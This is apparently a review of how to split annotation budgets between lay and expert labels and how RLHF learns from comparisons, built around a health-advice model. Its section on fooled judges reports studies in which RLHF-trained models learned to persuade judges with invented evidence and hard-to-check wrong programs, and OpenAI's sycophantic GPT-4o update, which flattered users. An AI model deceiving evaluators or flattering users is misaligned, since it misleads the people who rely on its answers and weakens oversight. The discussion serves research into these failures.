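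Mallen and Belrose gave Llama a new output layer with random weights, which probably enlarged the quantity-dominant regime. The model needed a fair number of labels before its answers could reflect what it had already learned, and weak labels are a cheap way to supply them. A method that used the model's existing way of answering yes or no might need fewer labels of any kind.

Each additional percentage point of accuracy also costs much more as the budget grows. It costs about \$27 between budgets of \$65 and \$257, about \$154 between \$257 and \$1,025, and about \$614 between \$1,025 and \$4,097. A developer should therefore decide how accurate the model needs to be before choosing how to split the budget.

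### When the price of weak labels changes

When each weak label cost 50 cents, \$257 bought only 63% accuracy with the basic method, compared with 77% at 10 cents, and the best plan for \$1,025 used no weak labels and reached 80%. When each weak label cost one cent, \$17 was enough to reach the 70% accuracy that had cost \$65. The price made no difference at \$4,097, because the best plan at that budget used no weak labels. The price of a lay rating therefore matters most to developers with small and medium budgets.

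The quality of the weak labels also matters. When Mallen and Belrose used a larger labeller, Qwen-1.5 4B, training on weak labels alone worked better, and mixing weak and expert labels helped less.

Language models can now label some data for almost nothing. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) reports a total cost of less than \$0.70 for choosing a model and using it to label 11,451 tweets. The study compared these labels with 1,497 human ones by training four smaller language models on each set. With equal numbers of labels, the models trained on human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Using all the machine labels, 7.6 times as many, reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

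At these prices, the developer can buy weak labels until they stop helping and still spend nearly the whole budget on experts. For the health model, though, checking the quality of the machine's labels would take some of the doctors' time.

### Getting more from the same money

Mallen and Belrose also tried four ways to improve on the basic method.

The cheapest method was to put a few labelled examples in the prompt without finetuning. This gave 58% accuracy and was the best option only for tiny budgets, such as \$5. Spending more didn't improve accuracy, since only so many examples fit in a prompt.

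Mallen and Belrose got better results by combining prompting with finetuning. They put two weakly labelled examples in every prompt and then trained in two stages as before. With a budget of \$65, accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, and with \$1,025 it rose from 82% to 84%. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the finetuning labels, but hardly at all on whether the prompt examples had weak or expert labels. The examples probably make the task clearer to the model, so finetuning needs fewer labels to draw out the relevant knowledge. The developer of the health model could therefore put forum replies in the prompt and keep the doctors' labels for training.

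The third variant, uncertainty sampling, changes which examples the experts label. After the weak stage, the model gives each unlabelled example a probability $p$ of being a "yes". Its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$. The experts then label the examples with the highest entropy. If the health model gives one piece of advice a 52% chance of being safe and another a 97% chance, a doctor would look at the one with 52%.

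With a budget of \$257, uncertainty sampling raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but results varied by one or two points across only three runs, so the gain may be partly luck. At \$1,025 there was no gain. Uncertainty sampling also requires a pause between the two stages while experts label the examples, and searching for uncertain examples may add to the cost.

A more basic weakness of uncertainty sampling is that the model can be confidently wrong. If it has learned from the forum that people should tilt their heads back to stop a nosebleed, it may give that answer a probability of 95%, and the question will never reach a doctor. Uncertainty sampling works best on mistakes where the weak labels left the model uncertain, so a developer should also send the doctors some randomly chosen examples.

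*RLTHF* (2025) describes a related approach in which a language model labels all the data and people then work only on the examples that are hard to label. It reports that this takes 6–7% of the human work needed to label the whole dataset by hand and achieves comparable accuracy.

The last variant added a version of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss to the weak stage, but it made little difference.

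With a budget of \$1,025, the basic method reached 82% accuracy with 30% weak labels, and the confidence loss and uncertainty sampling each reached 82% with 90% weak labels. The 90% split includes only about 540 expert labels, compared with 980 in the 30% split, so very different splits can evidently give much the same accuracy. The published splits are the best of those tried, judged on the test questions, and a developer would have to choose a split without those results.

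### Larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose tested whether the regimes persist in larger models by running the two-stage method on MMLU exam questions with Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The weak labels came from an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, and were right 70.2% of the time. OpenAI's finetuning service didn't allow early stopping, so they trained the Llama models without it too and imitated the service's other settings.

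Training on 256 or 1,024 expert labels elicited most of the 70B model's knowledge but didn't reliably elicit the 8B model's. GPT-4o-mini did so well even with ten examples, the minimum, that Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels would have helped. They take this as weak evidence that the mixed regime exists in larger models but at smaller budgets.

If that is right, a developer who should split the \$257 evenly between cheap and expert labels for a small model might do best to spend it all on expert labels for a large one. This holds only for knowledge the larger model already has.

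GPT-4o-mini differs from the Llama models in its earlier training and output layer as well as in size, so comparing the three models doesn't isolate the effect of size. Better evidence would need a family of models that differ only in size and include some powerful ones, but open families tend not to meet both conditions. The study also covers only a few methods, so others may be cheaper still.

Using a small model in place of human labellers may matter more. If human mistakes are easier for a large model to copy, as Burns and colleagues suspected, lay labels would stop helping sooner than these results suggest, and experts should get a larger share of the budget.

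Yes-or-no questions about short texts are also quite unlike the tasks for which expert supervision is scarcest, such as scoring an AI agent's attempts at a long software project. No budget in the table reached even 90%, but the health model might have to catch 99% of dangerous advice, and nobody knows which split would be best for that.

### Paying experts only for easy questions

A developer can save money without accepting worse labels by asking experts easier questions. For example, doctors can label advice about sprains and colds quickly and almost without error. If a model trained on those labels also does well on rare diseases, nobody needs to label the hard cases. Researchers call this kind of transfer easy-to-hard generalization.

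Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly with Llama-2 70B, on questions ranging from primary-school science to university science. They measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Their main score is the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

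All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to models that learned from easy or hard examples, and "untrained" refers to the same model given no examples. If the untrained model scores 50%, and training raises this to 60% with hard questions and 58% with easy ones, the SGR is 80%. Unlike performance gap recovered, SGR measures only the improvement over what the strong model could already do.

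The supervision gap recovered (SGR) was usually between 70% and 100% across several methods, from placing eight or ten examples in the prompt to finetuning on 160. Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples lead the model to give correct answers in general, including on hard questions.

Researchers compared easy and hard labels on a fixed budget, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, using between 10 and 320 questions. For the same money, easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. In a separate test on MMLU, they made hard labels wrong twice as often as easy ones. Easy labels were the better choice once 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Error rates that high are realistic, since people who have or are studying for physics doctorates can get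 up to 40% of some specialised questions wrong.

The method weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. For university questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade examples. The test questions may also have been in the models' pretraining data, in which case some of the apparent generalization was memorization.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are much less optimistic. They defined difficulty by how thousands of language models had actually done on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

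$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ is a question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and if the question is one unit harder, the chance falls to 27%. Kordi and colleagues sorted six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, finetuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Models improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on. On one set of exam questions, training on the easiest level helped with nearby levels, but the benefit faded by the middle of the range. When the training and test levels were far apart, finetuning sometimes made a model worse, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions.

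The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the questions that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for models. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between most human measures of difficulty and difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one mathematics dataset and −0.08 on another. A set of questions that people find easy therefore probably includes many that are hard for models, which may be why it trains them well.

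Doctors' fees for a label depend on how hard they find the question, so difficulty for humans is the relevant measure for a budget. The results of Hase and colleagues therefore apply more directly to the health model. Kordi and colleagues add the useful precaution of checking that the cheap questions aren't all ones the model can already answer.

That precaution matters even more in reinforcement learning. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models on 10% of the questions in a dataset, chosen by how often the model failed them. On school mathematics, Qwen3-14B gained 39 points from the hardest tenth and only 8 from the easiest. The reason lies in their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are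 wrong, none stands out and the model learns nothing. For a model that is right with probability $p$, eight independent answers all score the same with probability

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

This is under 1% when $p = 0.5$ but about 66% when $p = 0.95$ or $p = 0.05$, so the most useful questions are ones that the model sometimes gets right. Llama-3.1 8B, which started out weaker, could still learn from the easy questions and gained 37 points from them, compared with 40 from the hard ones.

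Pikus and colleagues needed the correct answers to all the questions to find the hardest ones, and a developer on a budget wouldn't have those answers. They also treated every label as equally expensive. Their claim that training on hard questions prepares a model for even harder problems is based on a 15-question competition, where the trained model solved six questions and the original model solved five.

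Difficulty seems to matter less when the feedback is more detailed. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model guides it token by token, so the student can learn something even from a completely wrong answer. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that training this way on school mathematics and on very advanced problems led to final average scores less than two points apart.

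### Budgets for written answers

The health model has to write advice as well as judge it, and the closest studies of written answers divide the budget in somewhat different ways.

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, compared examples made by people with ones generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Four of their eight datasets involved checking claims against a text, and the other four involved answering questions about one. They kept the total number of examples fixed and replaced a growing share of the human examples with generated ones. Replacing up to 90% usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot of harm. To study that last 10%, they used 5,000 examples in most cases, and including just 125 human ones gave reliably better results than including none.

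Ashok and May then estimated how many generated examples would match the benefit of 200 additional human ones. They fitted the curve $y = a_0 + a_1\log x$, where $y$ is performance and $x$ the number of generated examples. For one claim-checking dataset the estimate was more than 17,000, which makes human examples the better purchase unless each costs more than about 85 times as much as a generated one. The typical estimate was only 237 for another claim-checking dataset, but nearly 37,000 for questions about fairy tales. The largest estimates come from extending the curve far beyond the data, and Ashok and May advise against taking them literally. These estimates may mean that no number of generated examples would be enough. A developer can't assume that the ratio from one task holds for another, but a small set of human examples looks like a sensible purchase for most tasks.

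In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided the money between two kinds of annotation instead of two levels of quality. They spent part of it on demonstrations for SFT and the rest on comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on summarising, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics, with up to 20,000 examples per task.

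With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, the best splits favoured comparisons, often three for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 that were three-quarters demonstrations. Using no demonstrations worked badly in mathematics, where the original model tended to answer without showing steps. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed most of this problem.

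Mallen and Belrose also found that one kind of label is best for small budgets and a mixture for larger ones. But here the comparisons weren't necessarily less accurate than the demonstrations, so the similarity doesn't show that their regimes for weak and expert labels carry over to writing.

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, extended the experiment to models with up to 14 billion weights, to GRPO, and to demonstrations that cost up to ten times as much as comparisons. They looked for the whole range of splits that come close to the best one:

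$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\}$$

where $r$ is the share of the budget spent on demonstrations, $P(r)$ the resulting performance and $\varepsilon$ the loss that the developer will accept. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the range covered 55–75% of all possible splits on most tasks. It generally grew wider in larger models and when demonstrations were more expensive.

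But a 10% loss can be substantial. If the best split gives 80% accuracy, any split that gives at least 72% counts as close. Those 8 points are more than Mallen and Belrose gained by raising the budget from \$257 to \$1,025. The definition also explains part of the widening in larger models, because a model with a higher best score can lose more points and still be within 10% of it.

Wang and colleagues suggest trying five splits on the smallest model in a family and using the middle of the range that works. In their tests, this gave a split within 5% of the best for the larger model 94% of the time. But the trial includes one run that uses only demonstrations and one that uses only comparisons, both at the full budget. If both kinds of label cost the same, a developer who had to buy them would spend twice the budget to find out how to divide it. The procedure is most useful to developers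 who already have both kinds of data, perhaps from a similar task. For others, a small batch of expert labels set aside for testing is a cheaper way to see whether to buy more labels from laypeople or doctors.

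## Learning from the judgments of experts and nonexperts

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training, which may be hundreds of thousands of answers. People can't read them all, and different people's scores are hard to compare, because one doctor may give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give five. Developers therefore usually ask judges which of two answers is better. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the judges' choices, and use it to score the model's answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

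### Turning comparisons into a reward

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward for answer $a$, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that a judge prefers $a$ to $b$. This probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if $r(a)$ is one point higher than $r(b)$, and 88% if it is two points higher.

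Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, a doctoral thesis on learning from limited data, describes how developers fit $r$. They take a copy of the language model, replace the last step, which produces probabilities for the next token, with a layer that produces one number, and adjust the weights to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(y_i^+)-r(y_i^-)\big)$$

where $y_i^+$ is the answer that the judge chose in pair $i$ and $y_i^-$ the one that the judge rejected. If the chosen answer scores three points below the other, the pair adds about 3.05 to the loss. If it scores three points above, the pair adds only 0.05, so training mostly changes the scores that predict a judge's choice badly. The finished reward model then scores new answers during reinforcement learning, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

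The formula's result depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. A high reward therefore means only that judges would probably prefer an answer to the alternatives, not that the answer is good.

The size of a difference in reward reflects how many judges agree, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose 95% of lay raters prefer the friendlier of two answers. The formula fits this with a gap of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9 points. If only 55% prefer an answer that mentions a dangerous drug interaction to one that leaves it out, because many don't notice the omission, the gap is 0.2 points. A model trained on these rewards gains far more by being friendly than by mentioning the interaction.

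### How much one judgment can teach

A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if both results were equally likely beforehand. Mistakes reduce the amount. When a judge is right with probability $q$, the verdict carries

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits about which answer is really better. This is 0.53 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.12 for one who is right 70% of the time. By this measure, one verdict from the better judge is worth between four and five from the other.

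A demonstration carries much more information than a judgment. If a model gives each token of a doctor's 200-token answer a probability of one half, the answer contains 200 bits of new information for the model. Much of that information, though, concerns the doctor's choice of words and has no medical value.

A short written critique, such as "This dose is too high for a six-year-old," identifies the mistake and how to fix it. A reward model would need many comparisons to link the doctors' rejection of the answer to its dose rather than its tone or length. The developer could use the critique by having the language model revise its answer, then training on the revision as a demonstration.

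Comparisons make up for some of this because they use the model's own answers. Doctors will often see a mistake that the model makes every day when they compare its answers, but may never address it when writing from scratch.

Training a reward model on the comparisons and then using it to train the language model often works better than training the language model directly on the comparisons, as DPO does. This is surprising because, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, going through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling new answers from the language model can't create any about what people want. The likely reason it works better is that judging answers can be easier than producing them.

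### Why approval can take a model past its judges

A patient who couldn't write a clear explanation of diabetes can still tell which of two explanations is clearer. Training on such choices can improve a model without anyone writing a better answer, as long as the model sometimes produces one and the judges tend to prefer it.

Suppose the model answers a question well with probability $p$. It writes two answers, and a judge chooses one. When one answer is good and the other bad, the judge picks the good one with probability $q$. The chosen answer is then good with probability

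$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, this comes to 60%. If the developer trains the model until its answers are as good as the chosen ones, then repeats the procedure, the share of good answers rises to 70%, 78% and, after four rounds, 85%, by which point the model is right more often than the judge.

The same arithmetic works in reverse when judges tend to prefer the bad answer. With $q = 0.3$, four rounds reduce the share of good answers from 50% to 15%. The outcome therefore depends on whether judges tend to prefer the good answer on each question, which average accuracy can hide. Training on approval strengthens errors that most judges share, much as a low temperature strengthens errors that most forum members share.

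In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used people's comparisons of summaries to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the models' summaries to those written by Reddit users. This shows that training a model on people's approval can make it outperform the people who wrote its demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that a model can outperform experts, since the Reddit users weren't professional writers and the measure of success was again what people preferred.

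Judging an answer isn't always easier than writing one. A doctor can quickly see that a recommended dose is wrong, but confirming that a list of drug interactions is complete takes much the same knowledge as writing it. Checking a diagnosis may require examining the patient, which is most of the work of making one. Approval is therefore more useful when a judge can recognize a good answer by reading it than when the main danger is an omission.

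Swamy studies a related gap between a reward model and the language model it trains. He proves that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons produce the same result if the two models can represent the same set of scoring rules and training finds the best solution for each. He then tested this on the Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open language models. Both methods started from the same model and used the same human comparisons, DPO loss and settings. One method trained directly on the human comparisons. The other had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst.

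GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the second method's summaries to be better. Without any new human data, the method even improved a model that had already been through direct training. Swamy's explanation is that a rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than a procedure for writing one, so a model can learn it from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then uses computing power, which is cheaper than human judgments, to learn how to write summaries that score well under the rule.

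He tested several other explanations, including that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, and found the least evidence against this one. If it is right, the advantage should shrink on tasks where a good answer is as hard to recognise as to write. The experiment shows that a developer can get more out of the same comparisons, which matters a great deal when the judges are doctors. It doesn't show that either model outperformed its human judges.

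### Many cheap judges or one expert

If judges err independently and each is right with probability $q$, the majority of an odd number $n$ is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

Voting helps only if each judge does better than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time ($0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.35$).

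Real judges are usually not independent, because they have read the same websites and heard the same folk remedies. The table below compares independent judges with two other groups whose members are also right 70% of the time on average. In the middle group, everyone makes the same mistake on a fifth of the questions, and each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. In the last group, everyone always gives the same verdict.

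| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared error on a fifth of questions | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 70% |

With three judges, the first two groups look almost the same. A developer who ran a trial with three raters per question could easily conclude that the raters' errors were independent, then hire eleven and find that accuracy never passed 80%.

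If their errors are independent, nine lay judges together are right 90% of the time. At 50 cents a verdict they cost \$4.50, so they are a better buy than an equally accurate doctor who charges more. If the lay judges share an error on a fifth of the questions, no number of them can match the doctor.

Even when judges' errors are independent, it can be better to spend money on judging more pairs than on repeating judgments of the same pair. A label that is correct with probability $q$ is worth roughly $(2q-1)^2$ of a correct one. If each judge is right 70% of the time, three verdicts on three different pairs are worth 0.48 correct labels, while a majority verdict on one pair costs the same and is worth only 0.32. Spreading the verdicts works better because a reward model can average out random mistakes across similar pairs. Several judges per pair are more useful for testing a model, when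 the developer needs to trust each verdict.

### What happens when judges can be fooled

A model can learn to exploit judges' predictable mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval would make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. Each model learned first from demonstrations and then through reinforcement learning. For the stories, the study tested two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots' replies. For the programs, the reward depended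 on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the story answers and 10 students experienced in programming to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for a story answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

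| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the specialised reward model, judges were wrong more often than chance. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after reinforcement learning, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they weren't putting in less effort. The models' arguments had become more consistent and their invented evidence more plausible. Incorrect programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test a judge wrote.

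The programming results also suggest that the judges made similar mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two judges would have been about $0.49 \times 0.49$, or 0.24. A vote among these judges would therefore have helped much less than a vote among independent ones.

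In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute the earlier paper's evidence. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model for the story task was given the story, so neither could check an argument against it. The software also cut the stories so short that between 86% and 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. A model can't learn to answer such questions correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

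Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but perhaps not all of the original result. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study.

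Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information by design, because real judges don't have time to check long documents either. This is true of some human raters, but it doesn't apply to a language model that can't see the text it has to answer questions about. Their figures are still good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to please an uninformed judge. They are weak evidence of how often RLHF produces such a model when both the model and the judge have the facts. A lay rater of health advice is often closer to the uninformed judge, because the rater may be unable to check whether a cited trial exists.

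OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

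OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so user ratings may be only part of the cause.

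The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive. A trial that measures what users like can't reveal the harm of training on what users like, because both rely on users' approval. The experts' vague unease was the only independent evidence of the problem, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to it.

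Chandna and colleagues distinguish users' feedback from the judgments of paid raters. A user who asks whether to stop taking a medicine may want to hear "yes", but a rater reading the same exchange has no stake in the answer. For the health model, paid lay raters would probably be a safer source of feedback than patients' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, although both groups could reward an answer for sounding kind.

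### The limits of expert approval

Doctors would catch many of the mistakes that fool lay raters, but they can't judge nearly as many answers. Even Wen and colleagues' judges, who weren't specialists, earned \$3 for a correct three-minute verdict on a story and up to \$9 for one on a program. At \$3 per verdict, having people judge 25 candidate answers to each of 10,000 questions would cost \$750,000. In practice, the doctors judge a small sample and a reward model scores the rest, so the language model learns from predictions of the doctors' approval.

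Doctors also disagree, and sometimes no reward can represent their preferences. Suppose they compare three pieces of advice for back pain. A third of them rank exercise first, then painkillers, then a scan. Another third rank painkillers first, then a scan, then exercise, and the rest rank a scan first, then exercise, then painkillers. Two-thirds prefer exercise to painkillers, two-thirds prefer painkillers to a scan, and two-thirds prefer a scan to exercise. To match these majorities, exercise would need a higher reward than painkillers, painkillers than a scan, and a scan than exercise, which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same reward, so the doctors' disagreement would look like indifference.

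Swamy proposes scoring each answer by how often judges prefer it to the model's other current answers, instead of using a fixed reward. The method works towards a mixture of answers that no alternative beats more than half the time. In simulated control tasks, it handled cyclic preferences better than a reward model did. But picking a treatment at random from a mixture is poor medical practice. When doctors split like this, the question may lack a detail that would settle it, such as how long the pain has lasted, and it would be better for the developer to teach the model to ask.

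A more serious problem arises when experts agree and are wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The paper is mainly about AI systems that do safety research, but it gives a historical example. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of supporting evidence. Any number of them could have approved a paper that assumed the aether existed.

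Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model on reviewers' approval leaves it mainly with the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose a model that gives medical advice makes 100 kinds of mistake, and doctors notice 80 of them. Training on their ratings could remove all 80. The advice would be much better, but the doctors would find nothing wrong with it even though 20 kinds of mistake remained. A review by similar doctors would then overstate how safe the model is, and it would become less informative as training removed more of the mistakes they could notice.

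They also warn against counting opinions from a common source as independent evidence. If doctors approve sound advice three times as often as unsound advice, one approval raises even odds that the advice is sound to 3 to 1. Ten independent approvals would raise them to $3^{10}$ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten doctors relied on the same guideline, the odds might still be only 3 to 1.

Bowkis and colleagues base their case on argument rather than measurement, and they accept that science has often corrected its mistakes by testing and revising ideas. Medicine can do the same for treatments whose effects show up in patients, but this is harder for advice whose effects are rare or take decades to appear. Better training for judges and more structured discussion between them could help, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Breaking a hard question into easier ones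 might do more, although some of the easier questions would still require judgment, and combining the answers would require estimating how much their errors overlap.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer, but specialists may still know that certain answers are wrong. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's symptoms don't come from the heart without knowing what does cause them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such verdicts, which it calls complementary labels.

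Each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives an ordinary correct label. A "no" rules out one option. If $s$ is the share of ruled-out options that the model avoided choosing, its accuracy is approximately

$$A = (K-1)s - (K-2)$$

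With four options, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist ruled out. If specialists reject 10% of the model's answers, about 30% must be wrong. The formula gives the same result, an accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$.

A complementary label carries less information than an ordinary one, so a developer needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many to estimate accuracy equally precisely. That is about four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with sixteen options and 20% accuracy. The formula also magnifies the specialists' mistakes. With sixteen options, an error of one percentage point in $s$ changes the estimated accuracy by 15 points.

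The method worked well when the task was to sort medical abstracts by type of disease. The model's estimated accuracy was 70.4% using ordinary labels, 68.8% using complementary labels, and 69.7% using a weighted combination of the two, which had less random variation than either. The method worked badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports from sixteen industries, where the model was right only about a fifth of the time and the estimates from complementary labels varied widely.

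Yin and colleagues generated the verdicts from known answers rather than asking real specialists, so the simulated cardiologists were always right about hearts. They used the estimated accuracy to guide an automated search for better ways of combining several calls to a language model, and didn't finetune a model on the verdicts. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and the medical abstracts. But Yin and colleagues ran the search with both the corrected accuracy and the simple share $s$ and reported whichever worked better, which somewhat inflates the results.

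For the health model, this approach suits questions with a short list of possible diagnoses, each in a different specialist's field. It doesn't suit most written advice, because there are too many possible mistakes to list and ruling out one gives almost no information about the others.

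## When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

Most developers finetune a model on demonstrations and then on comparisons, hoping that the second stage will correct the first stage's mistakes. Those mistakes are harder to correct when forum members write the demonstrations and lay readers make the comparisons, because both groups make mistakes, often the same ones. How much the second stage can correct also depends partly on how far training lets the model move from where it started.

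### How far a reward can move the model

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model after SFT. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

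Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its highest value, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of differences in reward and keeps the model closer to its starting point.

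Suppose that after SFT the health model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 80%, so the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 4. If the judge scores the correct answer one point higher, training multiplies those odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the judge instead scores the wrong answer one point higher, training divides the odds by the same number.

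| Penalty | Correct answers if the judge prefers the correct one | Correct answers if the judge prefers the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ($\beta = 1$) | 40% | 8% |
| Weak ($\beta = 0.1$) | Over 99.9% | About 0.001% |

A real judge is right on some questions and wrong on others. Suppose the judge prefers the correct answer on 70% of questions and the wrong one on the rest, always by one point. If the model starts at 20% on every question, its accuracy rises to 31% with the strong penalty and 70% with the weak one. If it starts at 80%, it rises to 82% with the strong penalty but falls to 70% with the weak one. The penalty should therefore be weak when the starting model is bad, so that the model can change, and strong when it is good, to limit the damage from the judge's mistakes.

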